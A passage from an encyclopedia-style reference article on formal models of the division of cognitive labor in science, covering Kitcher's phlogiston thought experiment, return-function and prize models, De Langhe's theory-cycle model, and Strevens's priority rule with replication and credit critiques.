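# Formal models of the division of cognitive labor in scientific communities

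## Why a community may want its members to disagree

The division of cognitive labor is how members of a scientific community spread themselves across different problems, methods and theories. Every science has such a division because no one researcher can work on everything, and it is mostly unplanned. Researchers choose topics based on their own results and what they hear from others, and grants and prizes also influence them. *New Approaches to the Division of Cognitive Labor* (2010) describes the resulting coordination as "neither planned nor explicit". Philip Kitcher (1990), in *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, gave the subject its name and its central puzzle, which is that a community can do badly at finding the truth even though every member reasons well. Philosophers and social scientists have since studied that puzzle with equations and computer simulations.

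Kitcher introduced this idea with an invented episode from the history of chemistry. In the early 1770s almost every chemist in Europe accepted the phlogiston theory, on which a burning object gives off a substance called phlogiston. Antoine Lavoisier's "new chemistry" held that a burning object takes up oxygen instead. By 1804 chemists had abandoned the phlogiston theory. If evidence settled the matter, it must have begun to favor the new chemistry at some moment, and Kitcher supposes that this happened at noon on April 23, 1787. Just before noon the evidence supports the phlogiston theory to degree 0.51 and the new chemistry to degree 0.49. At noon Lavoisier performs an important experiment, which reverses the two values. Once the news spreads, all the rational chemists who held the phlogiston theory switch to the new chemistry.

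None of these chemists makes a mistake, yet the result looks wrong. Suppose there are a hundred of them. In the morning they all work on phlogiston, and nobody works on the new chemistry, which has a 49 percent chance of being right. By evening new evidence has raised that chance to 51 percent, and all hundred have switched to the new chemistry because of a change of two percentage points.

Kitcher imagines a "philosopher-monarch" who can assign scientists to theories and wants the community to reach the truth eventually. This ruler would prefer some of the chemists to be slower to see which theory was ahead. Both theories still have unsolved problems in 1787, and someone has to keep working on the phlogiston theory for the community to learn whether its problems can be solved. If everyone switches to the favored theory and it is false, nobody is in a position to notice.

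### Two standards of rationality

Here, an approach is any theory, method or research program that a scientist can choose to work on. Kitcher supposes that each scientist can rank the available approaches by merit. An individually rational scientist then adopts the one she ranks first. If all scientists follow this rule and rank the approaches alike, they all adopt the same one.

Community rationality starts with a goal for the community, such as eventually accepting the true theory. The community optimum is the distribution of scientists over the approaches that gives the best chance of reaching that goal. Kitcher's puzzle arises whenever this optimum differs from the distribution that individually rational scientists produce. The two may coincide when the rival approach is hopeless or there are too few scientists to split, since it may well be best then for everyone to work on the leading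 approach. Kitcher wrote equations to find out when a split is better.

Kitcher also separates two aims. A scientist may want to hold as many true beliefs as possible herself, or she may want the community, including its future members, to hold them. A scientist who cared mostly about the community would agree in advance that somebody may have to work on the inferior theory and that the job may fall to her. Kitcher declines to close the gap between individual and collective rationality by defining such altruism as what rationality requires. He thinks it differs from what philosophers have traditionally meant by a rational inquirer, and he concedes that it is an even more "bloodless" picture of real scientists than the traditional one.

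Nobody measures the support for a theory to two decimal places, but Kitcher argues that the puzzle remains if the numbers are replaced with ranges. A planner will still sometimes want a minority to work on a theory whose whole range lies below one half. A more serious objection is that there is no objective scale of support, because reasonable chemists can disagree about which problems matter most. That would change the picture a good deal, since ordinary disagreement would then supply some variety without any planning. Kitcher takes no side on this objection. He claims only that a community sometimes needs variety even when all reasonable people would agree that one theory is worse.

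### Believing a theory and working on it

The obvious solution is to distinguish believing a theory from pursuing it, that is, working on it whether or not one thinks it right, as the philosopher Larry Laudan had done in 1977. Every chemist could believe the better-supported theory while some pursued the other, and the community's chances of success depend on who works on what.

Kitcher accepts the distinction between believing a theory and pursuing it, but denies that it solves the problem. It is presumably rational to believe the better-supported theory because one aims to have true beliefs. He argues that a person with that aim should also pursue the better-supported theory, because work on a doctrine that is probably false will probably produce more falsehood. All hundred chemists would then work on the same theory. Pursuing the weaker theory begins to look rational only when one considers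 the scientist as a member of a group.

The claim that working on a less likely theory breeds falsehood is open to doubt. A chemist who works on phlogiston and finds that it cannot explain why metals gain weight when burned has learned something true, and even a solitary researcher may have reason to test a less likely idea. But Kitcher's conclusion can rest on a narrower claim. The planner wants some chemists to work on the weaker theory because enough others already work on the stronger one. That is no reason for a chemist who cares only about having true beliefs herself. It becomes one if she cares what the group finds out, or if something else, such as a prize, gives her a reason to choose the less crowded theory.

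### Kuhn on spreading risk

Kitcher credits the problem to Thomas Kuhn, the historian and philosopher of science, whose *Objectivity, Value Judgment, and Theory Choice* lists five standard criteria for a good theory: accuracy, consistency, scope, simplicity and fruitfulness. He argued that scientists share these criteria but can still disagree when they apply them. The oxygen theory accounted for the weights of substances in chemical reactions, which the phlogiston theory had hardly tried to do. But the phlogiston theory, unlike the oxygen theory, could explain why metals resemble one another much more than their ores do. Even a chemist judging by accuracy alone had to decide which of these successes mattered more, and chemists could differ about that without violating any of the criteria.

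Critics took this to mean that theory choice is irrational. In his 1970 postscript to *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions*, Kuhn replied that the variation is useful. Most anomalies have ordinary solutions and most new theories are wrong, so if every scientist treated every anomaly as a crisis, or embraced every new theory, science would stop. If no scientist ever took such a risk, there would be few revolutions or none. He suggested that relying on shared values instead of fixed rules "may be the community's way of distributing risk".

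Kuhn's scientists spread out across theories without trying to, because their criteria are loose enough that honest judgment takes them in different directions. Kitcher's 1787 story tightens the criteria until all the chemists agree, so the variety disappears but the community still needs it. Rueger (1996), in *Risk and diversification in theory choice*, separates the problem of pursuit (how it can be rational to work on a theory that does not yet meet the standards for acceptance) from the problem of diversity (how a community gets its variety if each member rationally works on the best theory). Kuhn and Kitcher take the two problems to show that the community itself matters to knowledge, but Rueger holds that one can solve them by taking into account the cognitive risk that a scientist runs in choosing a theory.

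Kitcher has two real cases in mind. The English chemist Joseph Priestley still defended phlogiston in the 1790s, when only a handful of others did. Kuhn had called him unreasonable for resisting so long, though he added that there was no point at which such resistance became unscientific. Kitcher thinks it was no bad thing for chemistry that someone gave the old theory every chance. The other case is the geologist Alexander du Toit, who went on developing Alfred Wegener's theory that the continents move in the 1920s and 1930s, despite apparently rigorous calculations that the forces required were impossibly large.

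Du Toit's case also shows why the puzzle is hard to escape, because on either reading of the evidence, what was good for geology differed from what was reasonable for the individual geologist. If accepting continental drift was as reasonable as rejecting it, geology would have done better with a more even split than it had. If the calculations really did count against drift, the small minority who accepted it seems about the right size, but du Toit was irrational to be part of it.

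Geologists accepted in the 1960s that continents move, while chemists never returned to phlogiston. Kitcher approves of the men who held out for each theory, and this is consistent because the value of a minority depends on what was uncertain at the time. But two famous holdouts are weak evidence, because people remember the stubborn minorities that mattered, and these cases don't show how many others worked for years for nothing.

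### Updating, networks and simulated scientists

Most later models replace Kitcher's "degree of support" with a probability and revise it by Bayesian updating. This means multiplying each theory's probability by how probable the new result would be if that theory were true, then rescaling the probabilities so that they add up to one.

Suppose that in Lavoisier's imaginary experiment, the phlogiston theory gave the result he obtained a probability of 0.60 and the new chemistry gave it 0.65. Multiplying by the prior probabilities gives 0.51 × 0.60 = 0.306 for phlogiston and 0.49 × 0.65 = 0.3185 for the new chemistry. Dividing each product by their sum, 0.6245, gives 0.49 for phlogiston and 0.51 for the new chemistry, just as in the story. So a result that the new chemistry made only slightly more likely is enough to move every chemist in Europe. Ten independent results of the same strength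 would raise the new chemistry from 0.49 to about 0.68, which is still far from certainty, and someone would have to run those ten experiments.

Modelers use a network to represent who sees whose results. In a complete network, everyone sees everyone else's results, so each scientist in a group of ten learns from nine colleagues. In a cycle, the scientists form a ring and each sees only the results of two neighbors.

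The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agent-Based Modeling in the Philosophy of Science* (2023) describes an agent-based model as a computational model that simulates individual agents in order to study what emerges at the level of the community. Each agent is a few lines of code that follow rules such as "observe, share, update" in every round.

Hallgren, Hyland and Albarracin (2026), in *Can Network Models of Science Do Without Pluralist Agents?*, modeled the dispute between the phlogiston and oxygen theories of combustion. In one experiment, 24 agents each hold both theories and assign a probability to each. For 80 rounds they receive noisy readings in which burning solids lose mass, as the phlogiston theory predicts. Then the world changes and the solids gain mass. Four agents still see the evidence clearly, while the other twenty get only a faint signal of it. When agents could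 tell one another which theory they favored, the twenty moved almost entirely to oxygen. When they could not, the twenty had not done so by the end of the 600-round run, even if they shared their estimates of the measured quantities. The change also spread faster on a complete network than on a cycle, where support for oxygen was still rising when the simulation ended.

This does not show that a community should put everybody in touch with everybody, because these agents do not choose their experiments. They receive the readings whichever theory they favor, and both theories stay available throughout, so early agreement does the community very little harm. Hallgren and colleagues point out that their comparisons do not test the benefit of keeping a currently disfavored theory alive, which is the benefit that Kitcher's planner cares about. To study that benefit, a modeler has to make the agents'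 work depend on their opinions.

### What a simplified model can establish

Kitcher asked whether individually rational scientists can make up a badly run community. One coherent example is enough to show that they can, even without data from real laboratories. If good individual reasoning leads to a poor division of labor under some set of assumptions, then it does not guarantee a good one. A model can also specify exactly which assumptions produce the result, which an anecdote about Priestley cannot.

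Estimating how often this gap appears in real science would require knowing how quickly extra researchers stop being useful on a problem, how well scientists can judge an approach's prospects, and who reads whom. Kitcher assumed that everyone recognizes the same exact probabilities and that one of the two theories is true. He defended the first assumption as a simplified version of what scientists already do when they sense that too many people are working on one method. The defense is fair, but the probabilities are still assumed rather than measured, and he claimed only that there are "specifiable circumstances, albeit highly idealized" in which the gap appears.

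The simulations are mostly in the same position. In *Exploring Scientific Inquiry via Agent-Based Modeling*, Šešelja classes most agent-based models of science as theoretical abstractions rather than models of a particular case or a typical kind of case, and she considers their function primarily exploratory. Some modelers try to get closer to the facts by taking their settings from data. *An Agent-based Model of Citation Behavior* (2025) takes its settings from the citation record of one field of biology, the study of the tiny vesicles that cells release, to concentrate on likely outcomes instead of all possible ones. Even so, the paper confines its conclusions to the model's artificial world and offers them as questions to ask about the real one.

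Even a claim about what can happen is worth less if it holds only for a narrow range of numbers, so modelers also test whether a result is robust, meaning that it survives changes in a model's numbers or assumptions. On his research page *Division of Cognitive Labor*, the philosopher Michael Weisberg reports that he and Ryan Muldoon slightly weakened two assumptions in Kitcher's model, and in a later one by Michael Strevens, and found that the models behaved in qualitatively different ways.

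## Kitcher's model of two methods and one prize

The choice between phlogiston and oxygen is hard to put into equations because it is uncertain both whether a theory will overcome its problems and whether it is true if it does. Kitcher therefore began with an easier case, the choice between two methods of solving one problem. Chemists want to know the structure of a "very important molecule". Method I is to take X-ray pictures and use them to rule out possible arrangements of the atoms. Method II is to guess and build tinker-toy models. Everyone agrees that a chemist has a better chance of success with method I, so they all use it, and they are still working on the problem.

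### Return functions and the best split

A return function gives the probability that a method succeeds for each number of people working on it. Kitcher requires it to be zero when nobody uses the method, to rise with each additional worker, and to approach a ceiling p, the chance of success with unlimited labor. He thought every method fit this description until the philosopher Stephen Stich pointed out that extra workers may lower the chance of success. For example, biologists who crowd into the field to watch a sensitive animal may disturb the behavior they came to see.

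The simplest function of this kind is p(1 − exp(−kn)), where n is the number of workers and k measures how quickly the method's chance of success rises as workers are added. At k = 0.1, a method needs seven workers to reach half its ceiling. At k = 1, one worker takes it to 63 percent of its ceiling, and three take it to 95 percent.

Suppose that N chemists are available, n of them use method I, and the rest use method II. The two ceilings are p₁ and p₂, with p₁ the larger. Kitcher assumes that the two methods cannot both succeed, so the community's chance is the sum of the two return functions:

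p₁(1 − exp(−kn)) + p₂(1 − exp(−k(N − n)))

One more chemist on method I adds about k·p₁·exp(−kn) to this sum, and one more on method II adds about k·p₂·exp(−k(N − n)). As long as one of these is larger, the planner should move people toward that method. At the optimum they are equal. Canceling k and taking logarithms gives ln p₁ − kn = ln p₂ − k(N − n), and therefore

n = (kN + ln p₁ − ln p₂) / 2k

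The community should split when this n is smaller than N, which happens when ln p₁ − ln p₂ is less than kN. So a split is best when there are many chemists, methods respond quickly to labor, or the two ceilings are close.

The following example is original to this reference. Let N = 20, p₁ = 0.6 and p₂ = 0.3, so method I has twice the potential of method II. At k = 0.1 the formula gives n = 13.5, and comparing 13 with 14 shows that the best split is 13 chemists on method I and 7 on method II. Their chance of finding the structure is then 0.588, compared with 0.519 if all 20 use method I. A community of seven or fewer should not split, because even the last chemist adds more to the chance of success by joining method I than by starting method II alone.

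### What prize-seekers do

The chemists who all use method I judge the methods by their ceilings and ignore what their colleagues are doing. Kitcher also considers a chemist who takes her colleagues' choices into account and wants to be on the team that finds the answer. If r people already use method I and s use method II, she picks method I when p₁(r + 1) > p₂(s + 1). This makes crowding worse, because each person who joins a method makes it more attractive to the next.

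He then imagines a neighboring country whose chemists are "ruthless egoists". They want the prize that goes to whoever finds the structure, and if a method succeeds, each person using it is equally likely to win. A chemist on method I therefore wins with probability p₁(n)/n. If she moves to method II, she becomes one of N − n + 1 people there, so she should switch if

p₂(N − n + 1)/(N − n + 1) > p₁(n)/n

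A scientist who chooses a method gets a chance at the prize. A larger team makes the method more likely to succeed, but more scientists compete for the prize if it does.

A distribution is stable if nobody on either method would gain by switching alone. Kitcher calls it attainable if the community ends up there from any starting point. He took the idea partly from the biologist R. A. Fisher's account of the sex ratio, in which parents gain by producing whichever sex is scarcer.

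If the 20 chemists all start on method I with k = 0.1, each has a 0.0259 chance of winning the prize. The first to switch to method II would have a 0.0285 chance, so she switches. Each of the 19 left on method I then has a 0.0269 chance, and a second chemist who switched would have 0.0272, so he switches too. A third would lower her chance from 0.0278 to 0.0259 by switching, so she stays. The community settles with 18 chemists on method I and 2 on method II. Its chance of success is then 0.555, and the gain over having everyone on method I is a little over half of what the planner could achieve.

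| Distribution | k = 0.1 | k = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone on method I | 20 and 0: 0.519 | 20 and 0: 0.600 |
| Prize-seekers | 18 and 2: 0.555 | 14 and 6: 0.899 |
| Community optimum | 13 and 7: 0.588 | 10 and 10: 0.900 |

The prize does not bring the chemists all the way to the planner's division. The planner considers how much one more chemist adds to a method's chance of success, while a prize-seeker considers her share of the method's whole chance, including the part her colleagues had already secured. Even if the planner split the chemists 13 and 7, a chemist on method II would switch, because her chance of the prize is 0.0216 there and would be 0.0323 on method I.

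At k = 1, the prize-seekers settle at 14 and 6 while the optimum is 10 and 10, but the loss is less than 0.001 because six people are enough to bring method II close to its maximum probability of success. Kitcher shows that for large k the stable distribution lies near n = p₁N/(p₁ + p₂), which is 13.3 here, provided that exp(−k·p₂N/(p₁ + p₂)) is much smaller than 1. This quantity is about 0.001 at k = 1 but about 0.5 at k = 0.1, so the formula is unreliable at k = 0.1.

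So "ruthless egoists" can do better than high-minded chemists, and sometimes nearly as well as a planner could. But this depends on the parameters. At k = 0.1, a planner would split any community of 8 to 17 chemists between the two methods, while chemists competing for the prize would all work on method I. Kitcher also mentions perseverance, personal and national loyalty, and even fraud as things that might bring a community closer to its optimum.

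### Methods that need a critical mass

In the simple return function the first worker always adds the most. Kitcher doubts that this is realistic. A method may make little progress until enough people work on it, then improve quickly, then slow down again as it approaches its ceiling. He describes this S-shaped curve with an equation modeled on population growth. Let c be the share of the community that a method needs to reach its ceiling. (He reuses the letter k, but here a small value means a responsive method.) The return function is then

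p(3n² − 2n³/cN) / (cN)²

for n below cN, and p from there on.

If c is less than one half, the community has enough people to bring both methods to their ceilings, and any distribution that does so is optimal. If c is between one half and 1, the community can bring one method to its ceiling but not both, and it may do best to bring neither to its ceiling. If c is 1 or more, everybody should use method I.

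With c = 0.3 and the same 20 chemists, each method needs six people, so any split with at least six on each gives the community a 0.9 chance of success. But if all 20 start on method I, each has a 0.030 chance of the prize, and a chemist who switched alone to method II would have only 0.022. Nobody switches, so this distribution is stable and the community's chance stays at 0.6. The split with 14 on method I and 6 on method II is optimal and also stable, but prize-seekers who switch one at a time cannot reach it from 20 and 0.

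Kitcher concludes that self-interest can leave too big a community in the same poor state as individual rationality does. He means by "too big" that cN is large, so the trap comes from the size of the critical mass. If a method needed six people however many chemists there were, a bigger community would escape more easily, because the prize on method I would be shared among more people. With 28 chemists, a lone defector would then gain by leaving. His conclusion applies when the effort a method needs grows with the field.

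The remedy is for several people to move together. Kitcher imagines a community divided into laboratories, where graduate students follow when their director decides to switch methods. In the example, a lab of two is enough. If both move to method II, each has a 0.039 chance of the prize instead of 0.030, and others then gain by joining them until the community reaches 14 and 6. A lab of six could bring method II to its ceiling at once. Kitcher concludes that "a certain amount of local autocracy" can make a community more flexible. But a lab can also be too large to move. If 11 people moved together, each would have a chance of 0.3/11, or 0.027, which is less than the 0.030 they have by staying.

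A funding agency could also supply the critical mass. Viola (2015), in *Some remarks on the division of cognitive labor*, repeats an objection by the philosopher Alvin Goldman, who found it odd that Kitcher left these agencies out. Science has no monarch, but agencies can support a minority method directly. They can also work against minority methods, and Viola's example is the Human Brain Project, a large European Commission project to simulate the brain on computers. In July 2014 almost 800 European scientists signed an open letter asking the Commission to reconsider how it was allocating the project's money, because they feared for research that starts from the brain's functions and works down. Viola also thinks that national research assessments usually discourage unorthodox work.

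### From methods to theories

Kitcher then returns to theories. T₁ and T₂ are incompatible, and everyone agrees on the probability that each is true, q₁ and q₂. These add up to 1, and q₁ is slightly larger. Both theories face unsolved problems. The planner can put everyone on T₁ or divide the scientists between the two theories, and Kitcher compares the results at some later "time of reckoning".

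If everyone works on T₁ and it is true, the community gains u₁, the value of solving the true theory's problems and developing its applications. If T₁ is false, Kitcher sets the value at −u₁. The expected value of putting everyone on T₁ is therefore q₁u₁ − q₂u₁, or (q₁ − q₂)u₁.

If the community divides, it can reach what Kitcher calls a conclusive state, in which one theory has overcome its problems and the other has not, despite having had enough people to give it a fair chance. This is worth u₂, which is positive but less than u₁ because some of the labor went into the losing theory. If neither theory wins, the value is zero. Let p be the highest probability, with as many workers as it can use, that a true theory overcomes its problems. Kitcher assumes that p is the same for both theories, that false theories never overcome all their problems, and that there are enough scientists to give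 both theories everything they can use. The expected value of dividing is then q₁pu₂ + q₂pu₂, which is simply pu₂. Dividing is better when

p·u₂ > (q₁ − q₂)·u₁

In the imaginary Europe of 1787, q₁ − q₂ is 0.02. If p is 0.8, dividing is better whenever a conclusive state is worth more than 2.5 percent of u₁. If the leading theory had a probability of 0.8 instead of 0.51, the difference would be 0.6 and the threshold would rise to 75 percent. So the case for dividing weakens quickly as the leading theory becomes more probable.

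It also depends on the value that Kitcher gives to failure. He describes the work of a community that has put everyone on a false theory as "completely wasted", but he values that outcome at −u₁, not zero. If he valued it at zero, the condition would become p·u₂ > q₁·u₁, and even in the 1787 case u₂ would have to be more than about 64 percent of u₁. The negative value makes sense if believing a false theory does harm, for instance because people act on it. Kitcher says that his values can be adjusted to reflect different views of the outcomes, but adjusting them can change the answer.

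Here too a selfish motive can help. Suppose each scientist wants to be remembered as an early champion of the winning theory. Then the stable distribution puts a share q₁ of the scientists on T₁ and a share q₂ on T₂, which in 1787 would be 51 chemists on phlogiston and 49 on oxygen. Kitcher derives this for a community that already has enough people on each theory. His hundred chemists all change their minds together, so something else would have to divide them first.

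### How much depends on the assumptions

Kitcher says that he rules out success by both methods only to simplify the algebra and that allowing it leads to similar conclusions. In the example, splitting still helps when both methods can succeed, but by much less. If the two methods succeed or fail independently, the community's chance is the sum of their chances minus the product. At k = 0.1, the best distribution becomes 16 and 4, with a 0.530 chance of success against 0.519 when everyone uses method I. That gain is about a sixth of the earlier one. In Kitcher's version, method II can succeed only where method I fails, so its whole chance of success adds to the community's. Real methods often overlap. For example, X-ray pictures and a tinker-toy model can both lead to the right structure.

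He also assumes that everyone knows the return functions, and Muldoon and Weisberg (2011), in *Robustness and Idealization in Models of Cognitive Labor*, doubt that scientists often do. In the slow case, a small error could keep every chemist on method I. The first to leave raises her chance of the prize only from 0.0259 to 0.0285, so if the chemists believed that the ceiling of method II was 0.27 instead of 0.30, her chance would appear to fall and nobody would leave. At k = 1, the first to leave multiplies her chance by six. Even if the chemists put the ceiling at 0.20, they would settle with 15 on method I and 5 on method II and have a 0.898 chance of success.

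The time and effort of switching matter in the same way. Viola points out that a chemist trained in X-ray work needs weeks to set up her laboratory and read the literature before she can use another method, and sometimes months of training. In the slow case, the first chemist who would otherwise leave would stay if switching took away more than about 9 percent of her new chance of the prize. Viola concludes that a community that wants variety can create it more efficiently through different doctoral programs and hiring than by getting established scientists to switch methods.

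Kitcher also assumes that everyone can recognize whether an answer is right. Strevens (2013), in *Herding and the quest for credit*, examines how rewards for discovery can fail to spread scientists well across projects. According to Viola, Strevens argues that there is often no objective measure of a project's success, at least for some years, so other scientists have to judge it. Scientists on an unpopular project then risk having their results undervalued and losing their funding before they have anything undeniable to show. In the example, suppose a majority trained in method I would reject one in ten correct answers from method II. At k = 0.1, that is enough to keep everyone on method I.

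*Nothing Deceives Like Success* (2026) argues that if theories are hard to evaluate reliably, science has to tolerate disagreement and protect minority approaches. Kitcher's prize cannot protect them, because it works only if the majority will recognize a minority's success. The paper concedes that unlimited variety is impractical, since there are vastly many possible theories and a community that pursued too many would make little progress on any.

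### Where new theories come from

In all of these models, the approaches already exist when the scientists choose among them. De Langhe (2014), in *A Unified Model of the Division of Cognitive Labor*, objects that the scientists who work on existing theories must also invent new ones. If nobody spends time inventing new ones, the community eventually runs out of theories to choose from.

Kitcher's split might not last in any case. The economists William Brock and Steven Durlauf argued in 1999 that if a theory becomes more valuable as more scientists adopt it, a community tends to lock in to one theory, possibly an inferior one. In such a community, the same new evidence can change a few minds or many, depending on how many people have already adopted the theory. De Langhe accepts that scientists are drawn to popular theories, but adds that a theory becomes exhausted as people work on it,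 which makes it less attractive.

In his model, the value to a scientist of contributing to a theory is

(A + 1)^α / (P + 1)

where A is the number of scientists now working on the theory, P is the number of contributions it has received so far, and α measures how much scientists gain by specializing within a shared theory. More colleagues make a contribution more valuable, because each can take on a narrower problem with better tools. More past contributions make it less valuable, because less remains to be discovered. A new theory has no colleagues and no past contributions, so it is always worth 1. Scientists choose among the existing theories and a new one at random, with probabilities in proportion to these values.

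Suppose that α is 2 and nine colleagues work on a theory. After 49 contributions, a tenth scientist would find the theory worth 100/50, or 2, twice as much as a new one. After 99 contributions the two are worth the same, and after 199 the old theory is worth half as much as a new one. Once somebody has made the first contribution to a new theory, it is worth 2 to the next person who joins, so others begin to follow.

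A theory therefore passes through growth, stagnation and decline. During stagnation, everyone who might adopt the theory has done so, and its value falls but remains above 1. Someone who leaves at this point has little to offer others. When the value drops below 1, the people who leave can attract followers, and the old theory declines. De Langhe started his simulations with every scientist on a single theory, and the community repeatedly went through this cycle without a planner.

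He also compared these scientists with communities in which a fixed share always explored new theories and the rest always worked on existing ones. With 1,000 scientists, 100 rounds and α = 2.5, the scientists who adjusted to circumstances produced more total value than any fixed mixture. A community with no explorers did well at first and then ran out of ideas, while one made up only of explorers had as many theories as scientists and gained nothing from specialization. But when α was small, a community of explorers did best. De Langhe suggests this may explain why fields without shared textbooks, standard methods and specialized tools are organized differently from fields that have them.

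He calls the cycle "extremely robust" because it survives any change in α or in the size of the community. The number of past contributions can grow without limit, but the number of colleagues cannot exceed the size of the community, so every theory must eventually be worth less than a new one. The result therefore depends on the assumption that theories wear out. The theories in this model are also neither true nor false, so it cannot show whether the community finds the right answer, which was the goal of Kitcher's planner. Finally, inventing a theory takes only one turn and always produces something worth 1. If most new theories failed and a new theory was worth only 0.1 on average, the old theory in the example would stay ahead until it had received 999 contributions instead of 99.

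## Strevens on rewarding whoever is first

Kitcher's chemists compete for an imaginary prize, and real scientists compete under a similar rule, called the priority rule. The first person or team to make a discovery gets nearly all the credit. The sociologist Robert Merton described the rule in 1957, drawing on priority disputes such as the one between Newton and Leibniz. The reward is mostly prestige, such as having a disease or model named after the discoverer, and prizes and promotions may follow.

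Rewarding whoever is first can look unfair, since a team that finishes a week late may have worked just as hard and as well. Michael Strevens, in *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science* (2003), explains this rule as a way of distributing scientists among research programs so that society benefits as much as possible. He argues that it especially suits cases in which any success after the first brings little extra benefit, and he thinks such cases are characteristic of science.

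### Paying for contributions or for coming first

Strevens compares the priority rule with a scheme he calls Marge. Under Marge, scientists earn credit in proportion to their marginal contribution, or how much each adds to their program's chance of success, whether or not another program succeeds first. Under the priority rule, only the first program to succeed earns credit, and its members share it according to their contributions.

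Strevens does not specify the success functions (his name for Kitcher's return functions), so the numbers here are only illustrative. They come from Kitcher's slow case, which has 20 chemists, k = 0.1, and ceilings of 0.6 for method I and 0.3 for method II. I assume the two methods succeed or fail independently. Their chances of success are s₁ and s₂, and one chemist adds m₁ to the first or m₂ to the second. A planner who sees no value in a second success counts a contribution only if the other method fails. Under the priority rule, a chemist's contribution loses value only if the other method succeeds first.

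| Scheme | Value of a contribution to method I | Value of a contribution to method II | Resulting split | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marge | m₁ | m₂ | 13 and 7 | 0.522 |
| Priority, even race | m₁(1 − s₂/2) | m₂(1 − s₁/2) | 14 and 6 | 0.526 |
| Priority, method I always first | m₁ | m₂(1 − s₁) | 17 and 3 | 0.530 |
| Planner | m₁(1 − s₂) | m₂(1 − s₁) | 16 and 4 | 0.530 |

Marge puts too many chemists on method II. When the split is 13 and 7, a chemist on method II adds 0.0157 to its chance of success and would add 0.0156 to method I's, so she stays. But method I has a 44 percent chance of succeeding anyway, which would make her work on method II redundant. Under the priority rule with an even race, her contribution is worth 0.0122 on method II and 0.0145 on method I, so she moves. As Strevens describes, the rule still leads scientists to spread out, but it draws more of them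 to the stronger program.

How close the priority rule comes to the best split depends on which method tends to come first when both succeed. If method I always does, one chemist too many joins it. If each method is equally likely to come first, the rule achieves a little under two thirds of the possible improvement over putting all 20 chemists on method I, while Marge achieves about a quarter.

How the winning team divides the credit also matters. If every member got an equal share, as in Kitcher's prize, all 20 chemists in this example would work on method I. So Strevens's argument depends on team members getting credit according to their contributions. It also requires that a second success be worth little, that credit go to whoever is first, that scientists be free to choose their projects, and that they know enough to work out which project is likely to earn them the most credit.

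### A second success adds little

If a second success were worth as much as the first, 13 and 7 would be the best split and Marge would produce it. If it were worth half as much, the best split would be 14 and 6, which the priority rule produces in an even race. So the priority rule can be efficient even when a second success has some value.

Romero (2017), in *Novelty vs. Replicability*, raises a harder problem. A first discovery can bring most of the benefit only if it is correct, which for an experiment means that others would get the same result if they repeated it. Scientists establish priority by publishing, and reviewers check a paper's methods without repeating its experiments. The first scientist to publish can therefore receive all the credit before anyone knows whether her result is correct.

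Evidence from two fields suggests that this happens often. In psychology, a large project published in 2015 found that about 39 percent of published findings could be directly replicated. Scientists at the biotechnology company Amgen tried to repeat 53 landmark studies in preclinical cancer research and succeeded with 11 percent. Other researchers had cited the failed studies about as often as the successful ones.

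The rule also gives scientists little reason to check one another. A successful replication isn't new, and a failed one is hard to publish because standard statistics usually treat a negative result as inconclusive. In 2011 the psychologist Daryl Bem published nine experiments that seemed to show people could sense the future. When another team failed to replicate his work, the journal that had published Bem rejected their paper because it did not accept direct replications. According to Romero, such replications make up less than 1 percent of published findings in the social sciences.

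Competition can also make the first result less reliable. Tiokhin, Yan and Morgan (2019), in *Competition for priority and the cultural evolution of research strategies*, simulated scientists who race to obtain statistically significant results. Larger samples make a result more reliable but take longer to collect, which raises the risk that a rival publishes first. Over time the simulated population used smaller samples, and its science became less reliable.

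A defender of Strevens can reply that his argument concerns the choice among new projects, and that a community could support the checking of results in some other way. Romero accepts that the priority rule may spread scientists efficiently over new projects. He also thinks the assumption that findings are replicable is reasonable for the historical discoveries in physics and mathematics that Merton had in mind. But Strevens's model stops at the first success, so it doesn't show how many scientists should test that result, and deciding this is a large part of dividing the labor in experimental fields.

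### Credit reaches whoever was first

In practice, scientists who come second often lose less credit than the rule implies. Stein (2021) reports a study with Ryan Hill of races in structural biology, where a public data bank lets researchers identify teams working on the same problem. Teams that lost the race were 2.5 percent less likely to publish and 18 percent less likely to appear in a top-ten journal, and they received 20 percent fewer citations. If citations are a fair measure of credit, the losers kept about four fifths of it, which is closer to Marge than to a winner-takes-all rule.

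Credit sometimes goes to the wrong person. In 1935 Grete Hermann found a flaw in John von Neumann's alleged proof that no deterministic theory could underlie quantum mechanics, and hardly anyone noticed. John Bell found the same flaw in 1964 and became known for it. Rubin and Schneider (2021), in *Priority and privilege in scientific discovery*, use this case to argue that reputations grow out of many decisions by individual scientists, who credit whomever they first hear about, rather than a collective decision by the community.

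They model this with a network of 100 scientists. Each newcomer forms four links and is more likely to link to people who already have many. Two scientists then make the same discovery independently. The others hear of it one at a time, each from the nearest person who already knows, and credit the discoverer that person names. A discoverer wins if two thirds of the community credit them, and otherwise the contest is a tie. Scientists who joined early usually have more links, so news of their work travels faster and they win more often.

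This puts a group that entered the field late at a disadvantage, even if its members are just as able and nobody is prejudiced against them. In one version, members of the established group won about 42 percent of contests against members of the newer group and lost about 17 percent. The gap closed when the newer group grew to half the community. When the newer group stayed at 10 percent of the community and scientists strongly preferred to link to people like themselves, the gap could last indefinitely.

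Rubin and Schneider then let scientists choose between two programs, based partly on how often people from their own group had recently won credit in each. The community started at its optimum, with 70 scientists on one program and 30 on the other, and quickly moved away from it. Unequal credit may not fully explain this, because the community drifted substantially however much scientists preferred their own group, while the gap in credit closed when that preference was weak. Rubin and Schneider also note that the gap poorly predicts the distance from the optimum.

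They also accept that some races are so closely watched that the winner is known at once, and Strevens's argument is most likely to hold in those cases. A scientist writing an ordinary paper that few people will read has to consider both whether she will be first and whether anybody will notice.

### Scientists choose their own projects

The idea that scientists distribute themselves goes back to Charles Sanders Peirce, whose 1879 paper on the economy of research appeared in a United States Coast Survey report. Peirce was advising a superintendent who had to divide resources among projects. Strevens holds that today's funding agencies have far less power than such a superintendent. Viola replies that the important difference is the kind of power, because an agency can influence scientists' choices but cannot order anyone to switch methods.

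Viola adds that the freedom to choose a topic belongs mainly to tenured professors. Postdoctoral researchers and scientists in private companies often hold jobs tied to a particular project. If eight of the 20 chemists had such jobs on method II, no system of credit could produce the division of 16 and 4. Hiring can also make a division last, because a professor committed to one approach is unlikely to appoint someone committed to its rival.

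A defender could reasonably add funding and hiring to the model as further incentives, but the priority rule would then explain only part of the result. A field's labor might be well divided because of credit, a farsighted funder or chance in hiring, and Viola's cases don't show how much each contributes.

### Scientists know what others are doing

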